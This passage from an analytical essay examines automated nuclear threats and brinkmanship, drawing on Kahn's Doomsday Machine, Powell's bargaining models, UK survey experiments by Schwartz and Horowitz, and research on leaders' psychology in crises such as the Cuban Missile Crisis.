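Schelling used his box to explain risk. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described a more literal machine and argued against building it. In *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards* (Kahn, 1960), he supposed that the United States could spend 10 billion dollars on a device that would destroy the earth. The device would sit thousands of feet underground, connected to a computer and to sensors across the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set it off.

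Kahn also imagined a "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine" to deter lesser provocations. Its computer would monitor world affairs, and the United States would publish a "Soviet Criminal Code" listing everything Moscow must not do. If the computer detected a violation, the machine would destroy the world. In theory, Americans could then stop worrying about defense.

He judged such machines by six qualities he wanted in a deterrent: it should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, hard to set off by accident, and controllable. He thought the Doomsday Machine would probably beat every existing weapon on the first five. He rated it fairly well even on accidents because it would have far fewer buttons than a force of submarines, missiles and airborne bombers, but he still considered the chance of accidental or unauthorized use too high to accept.

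Kahn found the machine unacceptable because it could not be controlled. He argued that strategists focused so much on making deterrence work that they neglected what would happen if it failed. If this machine failed to deter, it would kill too many people, and nobody could intervene. Even a version that waited for a leader's order was unacceptable to him, because no country would spend billions to give a few individuals that power over everyone else.

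The same objection applies to a machine much smaller than Kahn's. Suppose a leader would gain 1 if a threat worked and lose 20 in a nuclear war. If he makes a bluff that works half the time, and loses nothing by dropping it when it fails, its expected value is 0.5. A machine that always fires when the rival defies it might work 90 percent of the time, but the remaining 10 percent makes its expected value −1.1. It would have to work almost 98 percent of the time to do better than the bluff. These numbers are again invented, and bluffing has real drawbacks, but a more effective threat can still be a much worse gamble.

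The criminal code also had problems. Moscow would hurry to build its own machine, and each government would want to publish its rules first. The two codes would almost certainly conflict, since the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side from having a Doomsday Machine. Even if only one side had a machine, Kahn doubted that anyone could write rules clear enough to cover every minor provocation, and he expected the first difference in interpretation to destroy the world.

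Kahn briefed officials on the doomsday machine for two years and found that almost all of them rejected it, apart from some scientists and engineers. In an extract from *On Thermonuclear War*, reprinted in *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Air Force Magazine, 2014), he wrote that he had once worried that some colonel would issue a formal requirement for the device. He thought most decision-makers would sooner accept a large risk of surprise attack, or give way almost to the point of surrender, than build one. According to a book extract published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW, Kahn was sure in 1961 that neither superpower had built such a system or ever would. The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a far more limited system.

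Kahn was confident partly because he thought Washington and Moscow both had a lot to lose. He was less sure about a future country that was rich enough to build the machine and desperate or ambitious enough to gamble. Such a country could use the machine to protect itself from attack, then invade its neighbors and punish anyone who interfered, probably without threatening to end the world whenever it wanted something. Modern researchers worry about much the same plan, with an automated nuclear arsenal in place of a device that destroys the earth.

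### Does the more determined side win?

The arithmetic above assumes that each side knows what the other stands to lose. The political scientist Robert Powell dropped that assumption in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987), which modeled a crisis between two countries capable of destroying each other as a series of moves made with incomplete information. The model gave a firmer basis to the idea of "critical risk", roughly the highest risk of war a state will run before it prefers to give in. In the example above, the target's critical risk was 5 percent.

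*Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell, 1988) presents a second model, in which each state is unsure of the other's resolve. Powell concluded that calling brinkmanship a contest of resolve is misleading, because the more determined state may lose, and a state can even become less likely to win as its resolve increases. Part of the intuition is that each side acts on its beliefs about the other. A government willing to run a 10 percent risk may still back down early if it wrongly thinks its opponent would run a 20 percent risk.

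This weakens a common argument for automation, that a state can win a crisis by switching on a machine to prove its resolve. Powell also found that reducing misperception can make a crisis less stable. A machine might therefore not make a crisis safer even if everyone understood its rules perfectly, though Powell modeled human governments, not machines.

Military strength also matters, though standard accounts of brinkmanship mostly leave it out. Leaders in some real crises had to choose between using more force and keeping the risk of escalation down. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, added this trade-off to his model and found that a challenger uses less military power when the balance of resolve is more likely to favor the defender. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* (2025) similarly models states willing to fight a conventional war over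 something they both want, at the risk that it accidentally escalates into a nuclear exchange.

These models suggest that the target of an automated threat has more choices than yielding or triggering it. If the machine fires when it detects missiles or strike aircraft, the target can still send ground troops, impose a blockade or supply weapons. A broader trigger would cover these actions, but it would also be more likely to go off by mistake. The owner would face Kahn's problem of drafting a "Soviet Criminal Code", a list of the acts that would bring retaliation, and a determined opponent would look for loopholes in it.

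### Testing the threat on voters and politicians

No government is known to have made a clear nuclear demand backed by a machine that could launch by itself, so there is no historical record to study. Schwartz and Horowitz instead ran three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Their main preregistered predictions were that people would find an automated threat more believable than a human one and would be more willing to back down.

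The scenario is set in 2030. The war between Russia and Ukraine formally ended in 2025, and Vladimir Putin still leads Russia. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is committed to defend. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

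In the first study, some participants read that Putin would make the final decision himself. Others read that a computer would make it, and that Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order. In the automated version, they also confirmed that the system was on.

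The second study removed the sentences about who would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz thought the original wording might exaggerate the effect, since a real system could include an override. The third study used the milder wording with members of Parliament (MPs). Because so few MPs took part, each saw both threats, in random order, while each member of the public had seen only one.

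| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 members of the public | About 1,060 members of the public | 117 MPs |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely if NATO crossed the line? | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No, about 39 percent for both threats |
| Did it make people less willing to cross the line? | Yes | Not to a statistically significant degree | Yes, by about 9 points |

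In the first study, 20 percent of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read the other version. Even so, between 42 and 47 percent of participants supported crossing it. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz report an effect of over 13 points on the public's belief. They say that survey had more than 1,000 participants, so the figure probably comes from the second study.

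Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to harm Russia's interests by making people see Russia as more threatening, want more military spending and be less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. In the first study, none of these attitudes changed significantly. They suggest that any explicit nuclear threat had already pushed these attitudes close to their limits. They did not ask the MPs these questions, so it remains unclear whether an automated threat would provoke a stronger long-term reaction among politicians.

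The two studies of the public support the claim that an automated threat is more believable, but only the first shows clearly that it makes people more willing to yield. The MPs were more willing to yield without finding the threat any more believable, which fits poorly with the theory that a threat works because people believe it.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' answers. The MPs may have made the same best guess about both threats but felt less sure of it for the automated one, since nobody can reason with a computer, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought voters would forgive them more easily for giving way to an unprecedented machine than to an ordinary threat. James Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, had made the related suggestion that backing down damages reputation and status less when neither side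 controls the source of the danger. If so, automation might make it easier for a target to yield without making it more afraid.

The design of the third study may also have affected the result. MPs who saw both threats could tell that the researchers were testing the effect of automation, and some may have answered differently because they thought they were supposed to. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge this concern and cite research that defends studies of this kind. Showing MPs both threats was reasonable with only 117 people, but it means the 9-point difference isn't directly comparable with the public results.

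### Were people responding to the threat or to the accident?

In the first study, automation also added more than 13 points to the perceived likelihood that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake even if NATO respected the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that this fear could help Russia, because a target that worries about an accident may prefer to back down.

The example with invented numbers suggests the opposite. Participants thought the automated threat was about 12 points more dangerous if NATO crossed the line and about 13 points more dangerous if it didn't. On average, they thought automation made both choices riskier by about the same amount, so someone comparing the choices only by expected harm would have had little new reason to yield. Yet opposition to crossing the line increased. Some people may have assumed that Putin would switch the machine off once NATO gave in,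 and others may have wanted less to do with a frightening situation.

This comparison is rough because it uses averages from two separate questions, and some participants may have counted accidents in their answers to both. In a useful follow-up experiment, researchers would tell some participants that Russia will dismantle the system as soon as NATO backs down, and others that Russia will keep it running. If the first group is much more willing to yield, fear of accidents gives Russia leverage. If the two groups answer alike, people are reacting to the machine itself.

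The MPs did not think automation made an accident significantly more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest they may have had more faith than the public that a government would test such a system well before using it. They may also have known less about the history of false alarms than nuclear specialists do.

### What a survey leaves out

When people answer a questionnaire about an attack, no real ally or city is at stake. They answer once, without consulting advisers or allied governments or receiving a second message from Moscow, and most MPs would have no direct part in such a decision. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that public opinion still limits what leaders can do, and they cite a review of 162 paired experiments in which elites and the public generally responded alike. The review helps their case, but the MPs and members of the public they surveyed differed on whether the automated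 threat was more believable.

The answers also fit poorly with a simple comparison of expected losses. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent, and a government that accepted that figure should fight only if losing Estonia would be more than 39 percent as bad as the expected nuclear attack. Some MPs may have pictured a single nuclear weapon rather than the end of the country. Others may have cared strongly about keeping a promise to an ally, or estimated the probability without using it in their decision. A survey can show that automation shifts people's answers by several points, but that shift doesn't measure the change in the probability that a government would surrender.

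The effect is small compared with what the earlier example required, where a machine that always fired had to succeed almost 98 percent of the time. Public support for a military response is not the same as the probability of one, but a leader who saw that 42 percent or more of the British public were still willing to cross the line would have little reason to trust his survival to a machine. Schwartz and Horowitz call the changes meaningful but modest, and advise NATO countries not to build such systems.

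### How would anyone know the machine was on?

The researchers told participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the machine was real, so participants didn't have to judge this for themselves. A government facing a real threat would want to know how the agencies could tell, because it is hard to prove what software will do. The owner could show its code to foreign inspectors, but Schwartz and Horowitz think this very unlikely, since an enemy might find a weakness in the code.

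Schelling noticed the same dilemma with older weapons. A country that proves its weapon can get through the enemy's defenses may also show the enemy how to defend against it. With an automated launcher, the most convincing proof would include which sensors it used and what readings would make it fire. An enemy with that information could try to blind the sensors or keep its attack just below the threshold. A third party could try to fake the readings and start a war between the other two.

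Schwartz and Horowitz list other ways to make the claim believable. A government could demonstrate the system, announce it publicly so that its leader would be embarrassed to retreat, or tell the rival in private. They add that the claim may be more believable if the country is losing a war or if its leader is known to distrust the army. But a demonstration would presumably use dummy warheads under controlled conditions, so it could show that the machine works but not that it is connected to real missiles during the crisis.

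They also argue that the target doesn't need to be certain the machine is on. With the invented numbers, this holds at least when little is at stake. Suppose the risk of war if NATO crossed the line would be 3 percent with Putin himself deciding, while a working machine would fire 90 percent of the time. A target that yields when the risk reaches 5 percent would then yield if it saw just a 2.3 percent chance that the machine was on. If the loss from yielding is 5 instead of 1, as it might be when the prize is an ally, the target yields only at a 25 percent risk, which requires about a 25 percent chance that the machine is on.

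This makes bluffing attractive. A leader who can gain something from a 2.3 percent suspicion has a strong reason to claim to have a machine he hasn't built, since the bluff gives him the benefit without the risk of an accident. His rivals know this and should discount the claim. Schwartz and Horowitz expect that a government caught lying would find its later claims harder to believe, and that a truthful claim today could make the next one more convincing. But a government can build a reputation for honesty only if others eventually learn whether the machine was on, and in most crises that end peacefully they probably wouldn't.

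The countries that delegated launch authority during the Cold War mostly gave up this kind of influence by keeping the delegation secret. Daniel Ellsberg, in *The Doomsday Machine*, calls their secrecy paradoxical.

Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council and a former president, did mention the Dead Hand in public in 2025. He had been trading insults online with Donald Trump, who was pressing Moscow to end the war in Ukraine. On July 31 Medvedev wrote that Trump should remember how dangerous the Dead Hand could be, while jokingly calling it nonexistent. The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move to "appropriate regions". He did not say whether they carried nuclear missiles or merely ran on nuclear power, and the Kremlin played down the announcement.

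This was a poor test of an automated threat. Medvedev didn't say that anyone had switched the system on, and he set no condition that Trump could meet to make it safe again. He also had no known authority over nuclear launch. But Trump did respond to a vague reference to a machine with a vague military signal, when in theory he should have become more cautious. American submarines are always at sea and their positions are secret, so outsiders couldn't check Trump's claim any better than Medvedev's.

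### When both sides give up control

A driver who throws out the steering wheel wins a game of chicken only if the other driver can still steer. Kahn called this kind of strategy the "rationality of irrationality". It can make sense to commit to doing something terrible, even though it would make no sense to do it when the time came. He warned that both sides would try this, and that the game could then end in disaster.

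Suppose Russia has a machine that will launch nuclear weapons if NATO aircraft attack its troops in Estonia. NATO, unaware of this, sets its own aircraft to attack automatically unless the troops leave by Friday. Either system might have made a human opponent back down. Together, they will start a nuclear war on Friday unless Russia withdraws in time or one side has kept a way to override its system. Schelling described an ordinary version of this failure, in which each side commits itself before it has clearly heard that the other has already done so.

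The advantage therefore goes to whoever commits first and makes sure the other side knows. This encourages haste, as in Kahn's race to publish a criminal code. It also gives a government a reason not to listen, since a threat it hasn't received can't influence it. When human leaders are in control, a late or garbled message can still lead to a telephone call and a retreat. An automatic system could back down in the same situation only if somebody had planned for such a message.

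Defence in Depth's *AI Arms and Influence* (2019) describes a scenario in which both sides hand control to AI systems that can escalate and respond to each other's moves. The systems might not fight to total destruction, but it is unclear when either would accept defeat, because machines don't feel intimidated as people do. A leader who gives up control to frighten a rival is relying on the other side being run by someone who can be frightened into backing down. If the rival has automated too, the rival leader may be just as unable to stop the war.

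## What does human psychology do at the brink, and what changes when a machine can act?

A leader who makes an automated threat hopes to frighten the other side into giving way. But threats also make people angry, and angry people take more risks. Schelling paid little attention to this and mostly treated leaders as people who weigh possible gains against possible losses.

Pauly and McDermott think this leaves a gap in the theory. After an accident, a leader still has to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. A perfectly rational leader wouldn't, so the accident shouldn't frighten anybody. Robert Powell made a similar argument in 1985, that a threat that leaves something to chance still depends on someone acting irrationally.

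Pauly and McDermott argue that chance and choice can exist together. Leaders keep the power to decide, but anger, fear, pride and bias make their decisions hard to predict, sometimes even for the leaders themselves. A rival may concede because it can't rule out that they will make a disastrous choice. In Pauly and McDermott's version of Schelling's cliff, a climber who slips probably lands on a ledge a little way down, injured but still able to climb back up or jump, so the danger comes from both the slip and what the climber does next.

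Accounts of nuclear brinkmanship trace the danger to accidents, to leaders who lose control of themselves, and to leaders who lose control of other people. A machine would affect each of these differently. Nobody has observed a nuclear crisis in which a machine could launch weapons by itself, so the claims about machines below are inferences unless evidence is given.

### Two spy planes on the same day

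On October 27, 1962, a Soviet missile regiment shot down an American U-2 over Cuba, killing its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. *P. Ivanov and R. Malinovsky to N. S. Khrushchev*, a report dated the next day, says the regiment fired to keep the plane's photographs out of American hands. Unredacted's *Document Friday the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2010) adds that the troops feared the plane would find nuclear cruise missiles near the American base at Guantánamo Bay.

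Kennedy had agreed to retaliate immediately if a missile site shot down a U-2. When one did several days later, General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reminded him of this and demanded an attack on the site, according to History News Network. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, pointed out that the other side had fired the first shot. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted an excuse to attack the next day. Kennedy was reluctant even to announce the loss without reliable confirmation, and asked whether the Cuban government admitted shooting the plane down.

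At nine that evening, Kennedy said he would order air attacks on the missile sites if anyone fired on American planes the next day and if he knew by then how the United Nations chief's talks with the Russians had gone, according to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee*. The State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27* records that the heads of the Air Force and Army also opposed attacking a single site. The Army chief feared that Khrushchev might fire one of his missiles in return. But the Joint Chiefs did not favor restraint in general, since they had just recommended attacking Cuba within two days.

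The other U-2, flown by Captain Charles Maultsby, got lost and strayed over the Chukotka Peninsula in the Soviet Far East, where Soviet fighters chased it. Dobbs (2008) reconstructed the flight from government documents and Maultsby's journals, and notes that America's nuclear bomber force was then at DEFCON 2, one step below full readiness for war. For an hour and a quarter, the Air Force did not tell Kennedy or McNamara that the plane was missing, according to History News Network (2008). The American fighters that took off to meet Maultsby carried nuclear air-to-air missiles because alert procedures required them. In his letter of October 28 agreeing to remove the Soviet missiles from Cuba, Khrushchev complained that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the U-2 for a nuclear bomber.

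Neither incident led to war, because both leaders chose not to respond with force. This supports Pauly and McDermott's claim that leaders still have a choice after an accident. It is harder to show that emotion determined their choices. Kennedy may have been frightened, or he may have calculated, as the Air Force chief did, that attacking one site risked a lot for little gain. But Kennedy, Taylor and Nitze reacted differently to the same news, so even a rival who knew all the facts could not have predicted the American response with much confidence.

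### Why leaders expect to stay in control

People at the top of a hierarchy tend to overestimate how much they control events, a bias psychologists call the illusion of control. A leader with this bias may put forces on alert or send them close to the enemy because he expects to manage whatever happens. But nobody told Kennedy about the Maultsby flight for an hour, so he could not manage it during that time.

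Leaders also tend to see an adversary as more centrally directed than it is. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that they know their own government is divided and assume the adversary knows it too. During the Cold War, American officials often treated the Soviet Union as a single unit, while expecting Moscow to understand that Congress might overrule them. A government that thinks this way can easily assume that the other side's accident was ordered.

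This bias also makes brinkmanship harder. In a roundtable also titled *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), the political scientist Joshua Rovner argued that a leader who exaggerates an enemy's competence won't believe its forces are close to an accident. A warning that "things may get out of hand" would sound like a bluff, which could make the risk of accidents less useful as a threat. If a real accident happened, the same leader would be inclined to think it was deliberate, which could make the accident more dangerous.

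Marika Landau-Wells, another contributor, pointed out that brinkmanship depends on what the target believes. The target tries to imagine how the crisis could end in a nuclear launch. It will find fewer plausible paths if it remembers that people can choose not to respond to an accident, and more if it then considers how people behave when angry or humiliated.

Automation could strengthen both biases. Someone who has approved a machine's rules may feel more in control than someone who relies on a distant officer, even if the rules handle an unexpected event badly. An enemy may find it harder to believe that a machine acted against its owner's wishes, since somebody programmed it and machines have no ambitions.

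### The retaliation that Kennedy put off

Kennedy had earlier agreed to retaliate if a U-2 was shot down, a rule an engineer could almost have programmed. A machine would have needed to detect the loss of the plane, identify the missile site and launch an attack. If one had been running on October 27 with no way to stop it, American weapons would have hit a site operated by Soviet troops while Kennedy was still asking who had fired.

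Khrushchev would then have had to decide whether to respond to the deaths of his soldiers. He might have accepted the loss, as Kennedy accepted Anderson's death, so the attack might not have led to nuclear war. But it would have come within a day of the agreement that ended the crisis, on an island where Soviet troops had nuclear weapons that Washington didn't know about. Kennedy avoided that risk because he could reconsider a rule that had seemed sensible a few days earlier.

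Pauses matter for ordinary people too. Landau-Wells cited seven experiments in which people who felt wronged by another player escalated the dispute if they could respond by reflex. Someone may have thought carefully for years about an automated response, but nobody reconsiders it at the moment of the injury.

A designer could add a delay, as the Soviet engineers did with Perimeter, but it would only postpone the launch unless somebody could cancel it. *Don't Be So Confident in Nuclear Decision-Making* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) argues that extra time helps only if decision-makers use it to check their emotions and biases. It suggests requiring a second person's agreement and giving political leaders checklists like those launch officers already have to follow.

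Machines can also prevent incidents. If the Soviet missiles in Cuba had needed an electronic code from Moscow to fire, local officers could not have shot down Anderson on their own. Such a lock would have left the decision to Khrushchev, whereas automatic retaliation would have taken the decision to retaliate away from Kennedy.

### Anger, fear and revenge

Leaders in a crisis have little time, so they rely heavily on quick, emotional judgments. Pauly and McDermott draw on research showing that angry people take more risks and feel more confident of winning, while frightened people expect worse outcomes and become more cautious. The same threat might therefore make one leader concede and another attack, and the person making it may not know which to expect.

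In earlier work, McDermott and two colleagues argued that the human desire for revenge explains why threats of nuclear retaliation are believable. Retaliating after a massive nuclear attack cannot save a country's cities, so a strictly rational leader might see no point in it, yet few people would count on that leader to do nothing. Diplomats sometimes appeal to the desire for revenge openly. In 1991 the American secretary of state, James Baker, warned Iraq's foreign minister that the American people would demand vengeance if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons against their troops.

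If revenge makes retaliation credible, a dead hand adds less to deterrence than its supporters suppose, because an enemy would already expect surviving leaders to retaliate in fury. It would mainly help a government whose officers might hold back, or whose enemy thinks it can kill everyone able to take revenge.

Revenge also makes a war harder to stop. Some strategists have proposed using a few nuclear weapons to shock an enemy into ending a conventional war. Pauly and McDermott doubt this would work, because the desire to hit back would probably lead to further nuclear use. An automated response could cause the same problem even if nobody on the side that launched it was angry, because its first strike would still kill people and the other side's leader would have to respond while grieving and furious.

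Leaders have sometimes pretended to lose control of themselves. In October 1969 President Richard Nixon tried to persuade Moscow and Hanoi that he might do anything to end the Vietnam War. Eighteen B-52 bombers carrying thermonuclear weapons flew toward Soviet airspace, and two of them came dangerously close to each other. A North Vietnamese official later said that Hanoi had recognized the bluff, partly because Nixon was withdrawing American troops and so had less force to threaten with.

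Even if Hanoi had believed Nixon was irrational, it could not have counted on concessions to keep it safe, because a truly irrational leader might attack even after getting what he wanted. A machine could have an advantage here. If it works and fires only under a clearly stated condition, the target knows how to stay safe, whereas no one can reliably say what will calm an angry president.

### How people weigh a nuclear strike

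Slovic and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, tested how much people's willingness to use nuclear weapons depends on how they see the choice. In the fall of 2024, they asked 2,957 American adults about an imaginary ground war with Iran, which the United States was expected to win. Participants could continue the war or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to end it sooner.

The researchers varied how many American troops would die if the war continued. They also told some participants that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians and others that it would kill 2 million. In most versions the bomb would prevent all further American deaths.

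| Projected American deaths in the ground war | Support for a strike killing 100,000 civilians | Support for a strike killing 2 million civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 100 | More than 20% | More than 20% |
| 40,000 | 50% | 35.9% |

When 100 American lives were at risk, support for the two strikes was similar, although the smaller would kill 1,000 civilians for every soldier saved and the larger 20,000. Support differed only when projected American losses reached 8,000 or more. Slovic and colleagues explain this partly by psychic numbing, in which people become less sensitive to each death as the total grows. Participants were also more willing to bomb to reduce American deaths from 8,000 to zero than from 20,000 to 12,000, though either strike would save 8,000 soldiers.

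The researchers counted how many of eight punitive views each person held, on matters such as the death penalty, immigration and whether some people deserve to suffer. People with five or more of these views were almost five times as likely to favor a strike as people with one or none. The 100,000-death strike had the support of 43.5 percent of Republicans and 20.6 percent of Democrats, but among the most punitive people in each party support was about 47 percent. Women favored a strike more often than men when the scenario gave a number for American deaths, and less often when it didn't.

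Later in the survey, everyone could choose among the ground war, the smaller strike and the 2-million-death strike. Among people who had first seen only the 2-million-death strike, support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6 to 40 percent. Many now saw the smaller strike as a reasonable compromise, and one called it a bargain. Among those who had started with the smaller strike, total support barely changed. The comparison also put some people off bombing, and 59 participants switched to the ground war.

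These experiments show that people's views on nuclear use can shift with the options they are given, but they don't test brinkmanship. The summary that participants read did not mention possible nuclear retaliation by Iran, and no machine was involved. The participants were also members of the public answering an online survey, with no responsibility for the result. A president facing Russia or China would have much more to fear, for himself as well as his country.

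### Does a machine remove anger, or move it?

Machines don't get angry or panic. If a machine carries out the final step of escalation, those emotions can't affect that step, but they can still affect the people who write its rules and decide when to turn it on.

Officials can write the rules for an automated system in peacetime, when they have time to argue and revise, which should reduce the effects of panic. But the people asked about the imaginary war with Iran weren't in a crisis either, and many of them still became more willing to accept a strike when they also saw a worse one. A defense ministry choosing between a limited automatic strike and an all-out one might accept the limited strike for the same reason. Slovic and colleagues recommend that nuclear plans always include real non-nuclear options and that governments require time for dissent. Planners could apply both recommendations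 to an automated system before anyone builds it.

A leader would probably turn the system on during a crisis. If he is afraid, turning it on might calm him, as former Soviet officers said Perimeter was meant to do. If he is angry about a humiliation, he might turn it on to punish the enemy for the next offense. He may regret this once he calms down, but that will only matter if he can turn the system off. Automation could therefore reduce panic while keeping a decision made in anger in effect after the anger has passed.

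Even a calm leader might not know what instructions to give the machine. Janice Gross Stein, a political scientist who contributed to the roundtable by Hymans and colleagues, argues that leaders sometimes discover their preferences only by acting. She quotes Schelling's remark that "we may surprise him for the same reason that we may surprise ourselves". Pauly and McDermott apply the point to Vladimir Putin, who may not know where his red lines are until someone crosses them. A programmer needs to know where they are before then, and even a leader's honest answer could be wrong.

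Stein's example is the war in Ukraine, where the United States supplied weapons in stages and watched how Russia responded to each. When it sent rocket launchers with ammunition that could not reach Russian territory, Russia did not escalate beyond Ukraine or use unconventional weapons. Washington could learn from this, although Stein warns that leaders may draw too much confidence from past restraint. If Russia had given an automated system a fixed threshold for escalation, Washington might have discovered it only by crossing it, with no chance for Putin to decide that the new weapons were tolerable.

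### Losing control of other people

A leader can also lose control because someone else escalates, as Khrushchev did when the officers shot down Anderson. An ally could also escalate. On October 26 the Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, wrote to Khrushchev that if the Americans invaded, that would be the moment to eliminate the danger forever, apparently by nuclear war. An out-of-control partner is supposed to frighten the enemy, but Castro seems to have frightened Khrushchev. According to Unredacted, the letter probably contributed to Khrushchev's decision to withdraw the missiles.

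Pauly and McDermott's most useful case for thinking about machines is the 1757 siege of Fort William Henry. The French general, Louis-Joseph de Montcalm, warned the British defenders that once his cannon fired, he might not be able to restrain his Indigenous allies. The British held out for another week, then surrendered on a promise of safe passage. Montcalm failed to explain the terms to his allies, many of whom had come for plunder and felt the French had cheated them. The allies attacked the retreating British column, causing dozens of casualties.

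Montcalm's threat did not bring a quick surrender, and when the surrender came, he couldn't keep his side of the bargain. A machine would not resent losing plunder, but it would still need to receive and follow new instructions after a settlement. An owner who has advertised that nobody can control the machine will have trouble credibly promising that it will stop.

Replacing officers with machines would remove one source of disobedience. In September 1944 Arthur Harris, who led Britain's bomber force, received clear orders to concentrate on German oil and transport, but he kept bombing cities. Software would not disobey out of stubbornness, but it also would not refuse a bad order out of conscience or doubt. An officer's refusal can prevent escalation as well as cause it, and which effect matters more depends on whether the government or its officers are more likely to be wrong in a crisis.

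Taking people out of one side's decision to attack does not calm the other side. Suppose an autonomous drone sinks a warship. The drone's owner may be calm and may not know about the attack yet, but the government that lost the ship can still be angry and decide to retaliate. Pauly and McDermott include limited war among the ways to lose control of others for much the same reason, since the enemy makes the next decision.

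### Would the victim blame the machine?

A government that believed the drone had malfunctioned might treat the sinking as an accident. Pauly and McDermott list four airliners that military forces shot down between 1983 and 2020. Several of these shootdowns killed hundreds of people, but none of the victims' governments went to war in response. A government that can direct its anger at faulty software may find it easier to accept an apology and compensation.

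The attacked government is more likely to blame the machine's owner. A machine can't feel punishment, so a leader who wants revenge has to take it on people. A government that sees its enemy as tightly organized will also suspect that someone ordered the attack and is using the machine as an excuse. That suspicion would often be reasonable, because a state that wanted to attack without taking responsibility would also blame the machine.

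The owner also chose to give up control. In the roundtable's introduction, Jacques Hymans recalled Marc Trachtenberg's argument that the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, decided in 1914 to stop trying to prevent war and let events take their course. Trachtenberg rejected the idea that European leaders had lost control of events. A victim could make the same argument about a leader who turned on an autonomous weapon, especially if he had boasted beforehand that nobody could stop it.

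Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities by telling different groups that the same sinking was caused by a captain acting without orders, a drone following its rules or a drone that malfunctioned. They could then ask participants whom they blame and how they would retaliate. Half of each group could also read that the weapon's owner had earlier used it to make a threat. If that information increased support for retaliation, a leader who used automation to gain leverage would give up a plausible excuse.

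### Johnson's case that AI makes things worse

Johnson applies much of this psychology to wars fought with AI. He accepts that software could sort large amounts of information and reduce the mental strain on leaders, but he expects faster systems to speed up the fighting and leave less time to think. Under that pressure, people fall back on what they already believe about the enemy and overlook subtle signs of restraint. A leader who thinks the enemy is hostile will read unclear evidence as hostile, and may make the next decision before anyone corrects him.

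Johnson adds that people may trust an algorithm because it seems scientific or faster than they are, a form of automation bias. They may also keep believing they control AI even as it takes over more of their judgment. Outside the command center, automated social media accounts can spread inflammatory lies, and leaders who have committed themselves in public may feel unable to consider a compromise. He concludes that these dangers outweigh any likely bargaining advantage from leaving something to chance in AI-enabled war.

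Johnson admits that his arguments are "mostly deductive" because evidence on nuclear escalation is limited. Several also rest on the same research that Pauly and McDermott use, including work on the illusion of control and the tendency to see enemies as centrally directed, so agreement between the two works is not independent confirmation. His claim about time is the least certain. If software identifies a false alarm in one minute instead of ten, a leader could use the other nine minutes to think, or could find that the enemy now expects an answer within one minute. The result depends on how governments use the technology, which Johnson does not measure.

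### Fear as a restraint

The strongest challenge to all these warnings is that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Rovner doubts that emotion makes brinkmanship as useful or as dangerous as Pauly and McDermott suggest. He thinks leaders may have held back simply because they had a special fear of nuclear weapons. Eisenhower became anxious about carrying out nuclear threats during the first Taiwan Strait crisis. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev reportedly went pale when officials showed him estimates of what a nuclear war in Europe would do.

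If Rovner is right about fear, automation looks worse, because a machine can't be afraid of carrying out its instructions. Fear could still stop a leader from building such a machine or turning it on, but it could not stop a launch after that. Slovic and colleagues are less confident that fear will last even among people. They think memories of Hiroshima and Nagasaki helped restrain American leaders during the Cold War but have since faded.

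In their reply to the roundtable, Pauly and McDermott accepted that psychology may make coercion harder as well as easier, and said the net effect was still unclear. They conceded that luck may have played a bigger part than anyone likes to admit. With only about twenty nuclear crises to study, historians can't easily tell luck from fear or good judgment. Pauly and McDermott want researchers to produce more evidence through experiments, interviews and wargames.

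## How could people and machines misread each other's signals?

A government in a crisis usually has to convince its rival both that it will fight if the rival goes further and that it will hold back if the rival stops. If it shows only resolve, the rival may expect an attack whatever it does, and if it shows only restraint, the rival may keep going. Burgess Laird, a defense researcher, describes this aim in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), writing that states want forces that let them "avoid war without backing down", a phrase he borrows from his colleague Forrest Morgan.

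The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compares an American team led by people with one led by AI in a simulated crisis over Taiwan. The human team judged Kinmen and Matsu, two groups of small islands, indefensible and did not authorize force to protect them. But it escorted ships through China's blockade and told Beijing that it considered an attack on an American satellite an act of war. China backed down. The AI-led team acted more cautiously, and China invaded Taiwan. With only one game per team, the difference in outcomes could be due to chance, but the human team did signal both resolve and restraint.

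A government can't control how its message comes across. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* argues that whether a threat deters depends on how the adversary perceives and understands it. The sender and the receiver can each be a person or a machine, which makes four combinations. A machine "reads" a signal only in the sense that it sorts sensor data into categories, such as a routine patrol or an attack, and then acts according to its rules or training.

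### People misreading people

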